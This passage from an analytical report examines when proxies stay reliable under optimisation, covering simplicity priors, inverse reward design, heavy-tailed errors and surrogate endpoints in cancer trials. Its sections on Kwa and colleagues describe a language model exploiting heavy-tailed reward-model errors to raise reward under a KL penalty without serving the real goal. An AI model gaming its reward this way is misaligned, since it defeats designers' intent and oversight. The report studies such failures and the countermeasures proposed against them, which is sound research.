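In a simple version, the errors at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−d/L), where the length L sets how quickly errors change. If the last observed error, at the edge of the observed domain, was 0, then the variance of the error at a distance d beyond the edge is its prior variance multiplied by 1 − e^(−2d/L). In the table, the error and the proxy are independent, and each has a prior standard deviation of 10.

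| Distance beyond the edge | Standard deviation of the error | Correlation of proxy and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 L | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 L | 8.0 | 0.78 |
| 1 L | 9.3 | 0.73 |
| 2 L | 9.9 | 0.71 |

At a distance of 2L, the observations have almost no effect, so the analyst relies almost entirely on the prior. More data from well inside the domain wouldn't help, because in this version only the observation nearest the edge matters, provided it is exact. *AISC team report*, by a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, argues more generally that the best actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have a lot of data, so an agent always depends heavily on prior information about the proxy's reliability.

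The correlation falls to 0.71 instead of 0 because the prior made the error independent of the proxy. If the prior instead made the goal smooth and independent of the proxy, the correlation would fall to 0. Smoothness determines how far outside the observed range the data remain informative, but not what the correlation is farther out.

How far beyond the record we can predict the error depends on L. An economy with fifty times the highest GDP on record is between five and six doublings away. If L is one doubling, we learn practically nothing from the record about the error there. If L is fifty doublings, the error there has only 20 per cent of its prior variance. A law of nature is an extreme case of a long L, which is why physical proxies can survive so much optimisation.

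### Simplicity priors and the choice of language

Under a simplicity prior, the probability of a relation between proxy and goal halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Ray Solomonoff developed the most general version in the 1960s. It gives every computer program that would produce the data a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the appeal of a simplicity prior with a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever can be two lines long, but one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter, so it is longer. A simplicity prior should therefore favour another zero. If each zero stands for a domain in which the proxy matched the goal, the prior should also favour a match in the next domain.

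However, a relation can break in many ways, and their probabilities add up. Suppose describing a relation with a break takes 15 more bits than describing one without, 5 to state that there is a break and 10 to specify which of 1,024 places it occurs in. Each broken relation is then 32,768 times less probable than the unbroken one, but all 1,024 together are only 32 times less probable, so the prior probability of no break is 32/33, or 97 per cent. If the observed domain covers half of the places and contains no break, the probability rises to 98.5 per cent.

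Giving every relation equal weight would instead give the unbroken relation a prior probability of about 0.1 per cent. The 10 bits needed to specify where a break occurs raise that to 50 per cent, because they exactly offset the number of possible places. The 5 bits needed to say that there is a break raise it further, to 97 per cent. Both bit counts depend on the language used to describe the relations.

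Neth calls a language "gruesome", after Goodman's grue, if a switch from zeros to ones is simpler in it than a string of zeros. An analyst using such a language would expect the proxy to fail. If a program that translates one language into another is 100 bits long, the translation can add up to 100 bits to a relation's description, which would reduce the relation's probability by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. Offsetting the full reduction would take 15 independent passes at the 1 in 100 level.

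Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that the differences disappear with enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the choice of language matters only for "short" sequences, and suggests making every sequence long by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) answers that for any finite amount of data, some choice of language can outweigh it.

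These claims are compatible because enough data will outweigh the influence of any given language, but no fixed set of data outweighs the influence of every language. Neth adds that nobody can compute the exact Solomonoff prior, and that computable approximations don't always converge with one another.

For proxies, the larger problem is that the data come only from the observed domain. Priors based on two different languages can give the same predictions within that domain and different predictions outside it. People have to decide whether to rely on the proxy before they have the outside observations that would settle the matter, and acting may not produce those observations either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an agent choosing its actions with such a prior doesn't explore enough, so it can keep the prior's bias indefinitely.

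Attempts to find a privileged language have not removed the need to choose one. One proposal is to accept only languages that have a short translator into some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Another is to spread probability over all the languages. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), this produces the same class of priors as choosing a single language.

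In practice, analysts describe proxies in the vocabulary of economics or medicine, where the condition "until GDP reaches 50 times its present level" takes extra words to state. I think they are right to, because this vocabulary has worked well for prediction. But we know that from experience, and it can't be derived from the simplicity prior.

### The choice of a proxy as evidence

The commenter assumes that the proxy is drawn at random from those that correlated with the goal in the past. In that case, learning that somebody chose it gives us no evidence beyond its having passed that test. Under other selection rules, the choice is further evidence and enters the calculation as another likelihood ratio.

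Suppose a candidate proxy had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 of being robust, and passing in one domain has raised that to about 1 per cent. If the person choosing understands the causes well enough to be 50 times as likely to pick a given robust proxy as a given accidental one with the same record, their choice raises the probability to about a third. The ratio could be less than one for a manager who wants a target that is easy to manipulate, and their choice would then be a reason to trust the proxy less.

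*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea for robots. A designer writes a proxy reward with certain environments in mind. The robot should infer the true reward from the designer's judgment that the proxy suits those environments, rather than treat the proxy as the definition of what the designer wants.

They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good results in the training environment, M. In this report's notation:

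P(U | V, M) ∝ exp(β × E[V | U, M])

Here E[V | U, M] is the average value of the true goal when the robot pursues U in M. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer chooses at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best proxy available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(V | U, M) ∝ P(V) × exp(β × E[V | U, M]) ÷ Z(V)

Z(V) is the sum of exp(β × E[V | U′, M]) over every proxy U′ that the designer could have chosen. Without it, a goal that gave every behaviour a high value would look probable whichever proxy the designer chose.

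For example, suppose a designer whose training environment contains only dirt and grass chooses a proxy that rewards dirt instead of one that rewards grass. The designer has one of three equally probable goals: to prefer dirt and not mind lava, to prefer dirt and hate lava, or to prefer grass. The preferred ground is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β = 5. A designer with either dirt goal would choose the dirt proxy 99.3 per cent of the time, and one with the grass goal would do so 0.7 per cent of the time. The probability of the grass goal therefore falls from a third to about 0.3 per cent, and that of each dirt goal rises to 49.8 per cent.

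The choice is strong evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because the two dirt goals lead to the same behaviour wherever there is no lava. The prior alone determines how the robot should divide its belief between the two goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. One robot optimized the proxy reward as written. The other inferred a range of possible rewards and planned cautiously in case the true reward was one of the bad ones. The cautious robot ended up in lava in a smaller fraction of runs.

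The inferring robot also did better when two sensors that had matched in training gave different readings for lava, one classifying it as grass and the other as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer had defined the proxy directly on those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that had been trained without lava and could mistake it for the target.

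The experiment tests inference and caution together, so the success isn't due to inference alone. A robot this cautious would also avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They also acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias.

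### Later work on inverse reward design

Designers can provide more evidence by writing more proxies. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the method combines them as independent observations of the same goal. This resembles passing a test in several domains, and it has the same weakness if the designer forgets the same thing every time.

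In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues argue that a single proxy gives too little information, because it shows only which behaviour the designer thinks best in training. In their example, Alice wants software to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the software picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, but she never penalises overnight flights because the software never wrongly picks one. It later buys a cheap overnight flight.

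Their method asks Alice to choose between small sets of rewards selected to be informative. She might have to choose between a reward that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight, neither of which is the best available. Her answer reveals what she thinks of overnight flights. In simulations, after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. But the simulated designers answered according to the same formula that the software used to interpret their answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

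The interpretation can go wrong if the software models the designer's options incorrectly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots with false assumptions about what a person could have chosen. Some kinds of mistake affect the robot's performance, while others neither help nor harm it on average.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more basic problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's behaviour results from their preferences and how they plan, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable simplicity prior can't separate the true combination from others that would lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't provide.

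In inverse reward design, the value of β is an assumption of this kind. If β were −5 in the example with dirt and grass, the designer would reliably pick the worse proxy, and choosing the dirt proxy would make the grass goal about 99 per cent probable. It is reasonable to assume that designers don't favour worse proxies, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the designer's environment. This removes the dependence that inverse reward design uses to infer the true reward.

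### What the calculation settles

Armstrong and the commenter can disagree widely about the prior without disagreeing much about a proxy that has passed several independent tests. If a bad proxy has a 1 in 100 chance of passing the test in each domain, passing in one more domain is enough to offset the difference between a prior of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000.

The calculation does not determine how many accidental proxies would pass every test available today and fail later. In the earlier example, the probability of robustness could never exceed 9 per cent because 1 in 1,000 of the other candidates were of this kind. If it were 1 in a million, the limit would be 99 per cent. No test under present conditions can distinguish these two cases, so an analyst's answer has to come from the prior, through the distance over which errors stay similar, the language in which a break needs a long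 description, or the quantity that the analyst assumes to be independent of the proxy.

One way to estimate that share is to look at past proxies that people chose by the same rule and then used outside the conditions they were tested in. If 30 out of 100 such proxies stayed correlated with their goals, about 30 per cent would be a sensible starting estimate for the next one.

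## Whether an uncertain proxy should still be maximised

Whether to maximise an uncertain proxy depends on how much could be gained or lost, as well as on how likely the proxy is to be robust. Suppose a proxy has a 30 per cent chance of being robust, and maximising it would gain 10 units of the goal if it is robust and lose 2 if it isn't. The expected gain is 1.6 units, so the proxy is worth maximising. If the possible loss were 5 units, there would be an expected loss of half a unit.

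A common model of the uncertainty treats the proxy as the goal plus random noise, U = V + N, where N is the error W with its sign reversed. In the simplest version, the noise is independent of the goal. The result of maximising U then depends on how often the noise takes extreme values.

### Light tails and heavy tails

If the goal and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected value of the goal is a fixed fraction of the proxy score. That fraction is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. It is one half when the variances are equal, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, and 1/101 when the noise has ten times the goal's standard deviation. Because the fraction is always positive, the option with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected goal value, however noisy the proxy.

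A bell curve has light tails, which means extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

For example, suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and someone picks at random from those that reach a minimum score. The table gives the expected goal value for three kinds of noise: a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and a power law in which that chance is 1/x³ (for x above 1).

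| Minimum score | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law | Share of options that qualify under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1 in a million |

An option worth −1 needs two more units of noise than an option worth 1 to reach the same score. To score 5 or more, it needs noise above 6 rather than above 4. Under the bell curve, noise above 6 is about 32,000 times rarer than noise above 4, so nearly every option that scores 5 or more is worth 1. Under the power law, noise above 6 is only 3.4 times rarer. For a score of 100 or more, the thresholds are 101 and 99, and noise above 101 is just 6 per cent rarer than noise above 99. Options that score this high are therefore almost as likely to be worth −1 as 1, and the expected goal is close to its overall average of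 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give general conditions for this fall. They consider the average goal value among options that score at least t, and let t grow without limit. If the noise is independent of the goal, that average returns to the average over all options when three conditions hold:

- The goal has a finite average.
- The noise is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of the draws almost always accounts for it. (Formally, the chance that the sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single draw does, tends to 2.)
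- The goal's tail is lighter than the noise's by more than a factor of t. That is, for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) ÷ P(N > t) tends to 0.

They also prove that the expected goal instead grows without limit if P(N > t + 1) ÷ P(N > t) tends to 0, as it does for a bell curve, and the goal has a finite average but no upper limit. Exponential noise meets neither set of conditions, because its ratio stays at 1/e.

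"Catastrophic" in their title refers to a return to the average, the same result an accidental proxy gives. Independent noise can't produce anything worse, because for any given amount of noise, requiring U to reach a minimum also requires V to reach some minimum, which can't lower V's average. But someone who has already selected mildly can still lose by selecting harder. In the power-law column, raising the minimum score from 2 to 100 loses nearly all of the 0.93.

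Kwa and colleagues studied a way of training language models in which developers build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, which is supposed to keep it near the observed domain. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

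This precaution fails when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward follows the power law in the table, so outputs that score above 1,000 normally occur once in a billion. A model that produces them once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by more than 1 with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the reward followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 0.5 nats. If the extra reward is all noise, the model does no better on the actual goal.

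Kwa and colleagues looked at the rewards that two open reward models gave to random and machine-written text. The distributions mostly appeared light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Since other researchers had found that optimising such models too far makes the results worse, Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on the goal.

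### What happens to the correlation

The expected value of the goal can rise with the proxy score even as the correlation between them weakens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure this correlation among only the top-scoring share of options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation approaches zero and a strong one when it turns negative.

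With bell curves, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. Let ε be the noise's standard deviation divided by the goal's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that a person is "essentially fine" while the selected share is above e^(−1/(2ε²)). If the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 1 in 50 billion.

When the tails are heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than ε can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this would mean selecting at least the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The same high correlation can therefore justify picking one option out of billions or only one out of seven, depending on how heavy the tails are, which the correlation does not measure.

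In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's clearest example of the strong law, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law. With the power law from the table, noise above any level x averages 1.5x. If the minimum score is 10, an option worth 0 needs noise of at least 10 to qualify, and such options score 15 on average. An option worth 1 needs noise of only 9, and those that qualify average 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. Among qualifying options, the better ones tend to score lower. They find that the correlation between score and goal among top options can be as low as about −1/2. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options rises at first, then drops sharply towards its value without selection.

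If the goal is heavy-tailed as well, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal and the noise both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top options rises towards 1, so an option with an exceptional score is usually exceptional. When the noise has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, though sometimes only under extreme selection. In one example ε is 1/256, but the expected goal starts to fall only when the selected share is down to about 1 in 4 million. The rule against selecting a share smaller than ε is therefore far too cautious for some proxies.

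Averaging several proxies is only a partial remedy. It reduces the typical size of independent errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the average is still as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed error.

### Noise that depends on the goal

Independence between the noise and the true value is a strong assumption. Suppose 99 plans in 100 have accurate scores, all between 0 and 50. The remaining plan is a disaster worth −100, and its assessor is equally likely to overrate or underrate it by 200. The noise averages zero for every plan, but an overrated disaster scores 100, so any score above 50 belongs to a disaster.

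El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal can fall without limit as someone selects for higher proxy scores. This happens in their worst case, where the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy treats the user's original taste as counting for as much as 50 past items, when it counts for only 5. Across the 100,000 settings they tried, the goal and the proxy had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have achieved 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, because they made up both the user and the proxy's error.

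Light tails don't guarantee success either if the noise depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact unless the goal is between −1 and 1, where it has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. High scores then come almost entirely from options in that range, since a score of 10 is far more likely to come from noise than from an option that is worth 10.

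They put the limit of the expected goal at its average, 0. The correct limit seems to be 1, the top of the noisy range, because an option worth 1 is about 12 times as likely to score at least 10 as an option worth 0, and this ratio grows with the score. Either way, the expected goal stops growing. It would have grown for ever with noise of the same size that was independent of the goal, so making the proxy more accurate for the best options has made maximising it less useful.

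*The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the independence assumption. In their "benign" case, the proxy becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. They report that when both the goal and the noise have light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect. That can't be true of every kind of dependence, since the example with the noisy middle range has light tails throughout. For a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed noise, Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which over-optimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the noise's tail is.

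### Knowing only that maximising goes wrong

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what an agent should do if it knows nothing about the error except that Goodhart's law applies. He calls the goal U and the proxy V, the reverse of the notation in this report. W is the goal minus the proxy in both.

He starts from his symmetric prior, under which each error function and its mirror image cancel out. The agent should then maximise the proxy without restraint, even if it is certain the proxy is imperfect.

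He then adds one fact. Let π₀ be some default policy, such as carrying on as before, and let π* be the policy that maximises U. The agent learns that maximising the proxy is worse for the goal than the default:

V(π₀) > V(π*)

Since V = U + W, this means that

U(π₀) + W(π₀) > U(π*) + W(π*)

and therefore

W(π₀) − W(π*) > U(π*) − U(π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher proxy score than π*. So the error must be worse under π* than under the default by more than the gain in proxy score.

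Each error function is a point in a space with one dimension for each policy, and the inequality rules out every point on one side of a flat boundary, or hyperplane. If an error function satisfies the inequality, its mirror image doesn't. Some functions and their mirror images both fail, including the function with no error anywhere. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent should maximise the proxy plus their average. Armstrong points out that the restriction is tightest for the most powerful agents, because they can raise the proxy furthest above its default level.

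For example, suppose the default policy has a proxy score of 0 and no error. A second policy scores 9 and a third scores 10, and each of these two has an error of +15 or −15 with equal probability. The agent initially prefers the third policy, whose expected goal value is 10. If the agent learns that this policy is worse than the default, the error must be −15 and the goal value −5, so it rejects the policy.

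But if the two errors are independent, the second policy still has an expected goal of 9, so the agent will choose it instead. A commenter under the post objected that if any error function is possible, the agent learns little about other policies from one, and will find a very different policy that raises the proxy in some equally bad way. Someone replied that a single bit of information can only help so much.

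How much this fact helps depends on how similar the errors are. In the example, the agent goes back to the default only if the two errors have a correlation above 0.6. Armstrong's claim that this one fact "dramatically reduces" the effect of Goodhart's law therefore needs something like a smoothness prior over policies. The commenter suggested assuming instead that the default beats every policy that does too well on the proxy, but wondered whether this was just a complicated way of describing a satisficer, an agent that stops once a result is good enough. Armstrong said that the agent would need other information to arrive at a good goal.

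### A robot with two possible goals

An agent that is unsure of its goal may still not compromise. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot moves along a row of three squares, at most one square per turn. One possible goal gives it a point for each turn it spends on the left square, and the other for each turn on the right. The robot gives the first goal 50.1 per cent credence and the second 49.9 per cent, and it cannot learn more.

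Over 100 turns, a robot that stays on the left scores an expected 50.1 points, and one that stays on the right scores 49.9. Dividing the time evenly gives 49.5, because the robot spends a turn crossing the middle. Always staying on the left therefore gives the most expected points, but it scores nothing if the goal on the right is the correct one, which is almost as likely.

Armstrong argues that this is not a mistake. Suppose two people each hold one of the goals, and neither knows in advance which goal the robot will consider more probable. A robot that picks one side and stays there gives each of them an even chance of 100 points or none, or 50 on average. An even split would give each of them 49.5, so both should prefer the robot that picks a side.

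The answer changes if the goals have diminishing returns. Suppose the first turn on a square is worth 1 point, and the next turn after n turns there is worth 1/(ln n + 1). After ten turns on the left, two more turns there would add about 0.30 expected points. Moving to the right takes one turn with no reward and then adds 0.499, so the robot should move unless it gives later turns very little weight. As long as it gives them some weight, it will keep returning to both squares for ever.

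Diminishing returns this mild produce an even split only because the credences are nearly equal. If crossing took no time, a robot that had spent 1,000 turns on the left would have spent about 969 on the right. With credences of 60 and 40 per cent, it would have spent only about 72 on the right.

A good compromise can be the best option even without diminishing returns. If a new square gave 0.7 points under the first goal and 0.5 under the second, it would be worth 0.60 expected points a turn. The left square is worth only 0.501, so the robot should stay on the new square.

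An agent can also neglect the true goal because other candidates are easier to satisfy. Suppose the agent gives 90 per cent credence to a goal it can raise by 1 unit and 10 per cent to one it can raise by 100. It will pursue the second, because the expected gain is 10 rather than 0.9. If the 100 only reflects a choice of units, putting both goals on a common scale solves the problem. But the ordinary methods introduce small distortions, and none of them helps if the true goal is complicated and a simplicity prior has therefore given it too little credence.

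### Whether Bayesian uncertainty is enough

These examples suggest a general remedy of maximising the expected value of V, given everything known about U, instead of U itself. In the power-law case from the table, an option that scores exactly 3 has an expected goal value of 0.88 and one that scores exactly 100 has an expected goal value of 0.04, so someone who knows this will choose the option that scores 3.

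*AISC team report* shows that the remedy works if the agent's beliefs are ideal. The agent then calculates an expected goal value for its chosen action that is right on average, whereas a proxy score tends to be too high because the agent picked the action with the highest score. In one of the team's simulations, the noise follows a bell curve whose width varies randomly between actions. A very high score then mostly indicates wide noise, and the best actions have moderate scores.

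In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. He starts from the intuition that averaging many roughly right functions produces another roughly right function, so if optimising one of them is dangerous, optimising the average is too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it breaks down, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

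His more precise objection is that Bayesian guarantees often depend on realisability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. If the true goal isn't among the candidates, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it gets. Demski thinks this is normal, because the world is much more complicated than any set of hypotheses that an agent, as a small part of it, could write down.

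He would also require the agent to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. An agent whose high estimates have repeatedly turned out to be too high should lower them. But calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection at extreme values the agent has rarely encountered.

An agent may sacrifice the true goal even when it is among the candidates. Suppose every candidate goal runs from 0 to 1, the true one has a weight of 0.4, and the others share the remaining 0.6. An outcome that scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others has an expected value of 0.6. The reverse outcome has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent chooses the first. Demski concludes that only a weight above one half guarantees that the true goal has any influence. He adds that the worst case is unlikely, since plausible candidates should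 overlap substantially with the true goal.

Armstrong replied in the comments that the true goal does have to be among the candidates. He said that his own research defines this goal as the result of a procedure that starts from observations of people and assumptions about how to interpret them, so a large enough set contains it by definition. He also argued that nobody has to foresee every future problem, because it is enough to define preferences under which a problem would count as one if it arose.

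His last point was that Demski's threshold of one half applies only when the true goal is roughly linear in resources. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of a resource between two candidate goals, and the true one has a weight of 0.1. If both goals are linear, the other goal gets everything. If each goal's value is the logarithm of what it receives, that value falls steeply as its share approaches zero. The agent then gives each goal a share equal to its weight, so the true goal gets 10 units.

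This reply is convincing for goals with a small weight, but not for goals with none. A goal the agent never considered has a weight of zero and gets zero units, whatever its shape. Defining the true goal by a procedure doesn't remove the difficulty either, because someone has to choose the procedure and its assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't identify them.

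Demski agreed that extra information of this kind reduces the problem but was unsure whether it could eliminate it. He preferred methods that work without a correct hypothesis, partly because people may not have an exact utility function for the agent to find. He hoped that candidate utility functions drawn from the same data would agree enough to make it hard to satisfy some while badly failing others, though he didn't think this was quite enough.

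### Stopping short of the maximum

The *AISC team report* agrees with Demski about what happens in practice. Designers can't write down an ideal prior, and even if they could, the calculation may be too hard. The agent then maximises an estimate of the expected goal value, which is itself a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to that estimate too. In the power-law example, an analyst who assumed the noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 would choose the option that scores 100, expecting a goal value of almost exactly 1, when the correct expectation is only 0.04.

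If an agent adds beliefs about how wrong its first beliefs are, the same thing can happen at that new level. The team still hopes the first level of Bayesian reasoning reduces the damage, but doubts that more levels would help, since an agent that could improve its beliefs this way should have used that knowledge the first time.

One proposed response to an uncertain proxy is soft optimisation, which means deliberately stopping short of the maximum. The best-known version is Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. It takes a baseline distribution of actions, such as what a person might ordinarily do, and chooses at random from the part of that distribution with the highest proxy scores. If it uses the top 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline. A disaster that the baseline would cause one time in a million can then happen at most one time in 10,000, whatever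 the proxy's errors.

This guarantee requires a safe baseline, but it doesn't require the true goal to be among the agent's hypotheses. Demski finds quantilisers attractive because they let an agent optimise harder as it becomes more certain of the goal. He also points out that choosing at random is often useful against adversaries, who can exploit a predictable choice.

Soft optimisation can do better or worse than stricter selection, depending on the noise. In the example with options worth 1 or −1, choosing at random from roughly the top half gives an expected goal value of 0.93 under power-law noise, compared with 0.03 for the top one in a million. Under bell-curve noise, choosing from the top half gives only 0.68, while stricter selection would give almost 1. The AISC team hadn't yet tested whether soft optimisation beats ordinary maximising in practice.

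## How often chosen proxies have held in medicine and product testing

To estimate a prior from past proxies, we need a field where experts choose a measurable proxy for a stated reason and someone later measures the outcome they wanted. Clinical trials and online product tests both fit, because the goal takes a long time to measure, so people act on the proxy first and can check the goal afterwards.

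### Surrogate endpoints

In cancer trials, the goal, V, is usually overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause. Researchers often use one of three surrogate endpoints, U, in its place:

- Tumour response records whether a patient's tumour shrinks by a set amount.
- Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.
- Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, after treatment meant to remove it.

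According to *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, European health assessors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expect a surrogate to predict the true endpoint and to capture how far a treatment changes that endpoint. Researchers test these requirements separately. A patient-level correlation shows whether patients who do well on the surrogate also live longer. A trial-level correlation, in which each trial is one data point, shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more.

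Patient-level and trial-level correlations can differ a great deal. Fitter patients may go longer before their cancer worsens and also live longer, whichever drug they take. That produces a patient-level correlation even if a drug's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on survival. Someone who pursues a proxy needs the trial-level correlation, because it describes what happens when people intervene.

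*Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* tested two surrogates for overall survival based on biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker after treatment for prostate cancer. Across patients, time to recurrence had rank correlations with overall survival of 0.23 to 0.41, while recurrence-free survival, which also counts deaths, had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.69. Across trials, treatment effects on time to recurrence explained 16 per cent of the variation in effects on overall survival, and effects on recurrence-free survival explained 56 per cent. Neither surrogate reached the prespecified threshold for a strong trial-level correlation. Recurrence-free survival did better partly because the same deaths count towards both it and overall survival.

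### Correlations with survival in cancer trials

For their 2015 paper *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues collected 65 trial-level correlations that other researchers had published in 36 articles. They classed a correlation as low if it was 0.7 or less, medium if it was between 0.7 and 0.85, and high if it was 0.85 or more. Effects on the surrogate explain about half of the variation in effects on survival at a correlation of 0.7, and 72 per cent at 0.85.

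Two studies of drug approvals used nearly the same cut-offs. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* covers 55 FDA approvals of cancer drugs, 19 of which relied on a surrogate that had been tested with the most robust kind of analysis. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* covers 73 approved uses with no documented survival benefit, 38 of which had a published correlation between the surrogate and survival.

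| Sample | Number | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published correlations, from Prasad and colleagues | 65 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| US approvals, from *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* | 19 | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Chinese approvals, from *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* | 38 | 55% | 18% | 26% |

The three rows probably draw on some of the same analyses, so they are not independent evidence. But all of them suggest that around a fifth of the surrogates researchers have tested track survival closely.

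The "low" group is harder to interpret because it includes correlations of both zero and 0.65. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.65 across many trials is a mediocre guide, but not an accidental proxy. The share of surrogates with some positive correlation must therefore be higher than the 48 per cent that Prasad and colleagues classed as medium or high, though their categories don't show by how much.

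The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) notes that nobody had validated them externally. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses similar cut-offs more cautiously, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. It considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is at or above 0.85, and invalid only if the whole interval is at or below 0.70.

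Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a prior of "virtually 0" for surrogates that oncologists choose. If only 1 in 10,000 tracked survival, a sample of 65 would contain even one such surrogate less than 1 per cent of the time, and Prasad and colleagues found 15. Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of them. If there were no real relationship, ten trials would show a correlation of 0.85 or more less than once in 1,000 attempts. (It would happen more often if the same deaths counted towards both measures.)

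The commenter who proposed "virtually 0" could reply that the claim covered only proxies chosen solely for their past correlation. I think that's fair, but it means the claim doesn't apply to most surrogates. Someone who started from 23 per cent instead would need only one more independent pass at the 1 in 100 level to reach 97 per cent in the earlier odds calculation.

### Proxies that nobody has tested

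Many surrogates in use lack such evidence. The two studies of approvals found no formal analysis of the correlation for 25 of the 55 US approvals and 35 of the 73 Chinese ones. Outside cancer, a study led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach examined 37 markers that the FDA lists for trials in 32 chronic diseases (Jordan 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*). For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis relating treatment effects on the marker to any clinical outcome, and few of the other 15 had strong evidence.

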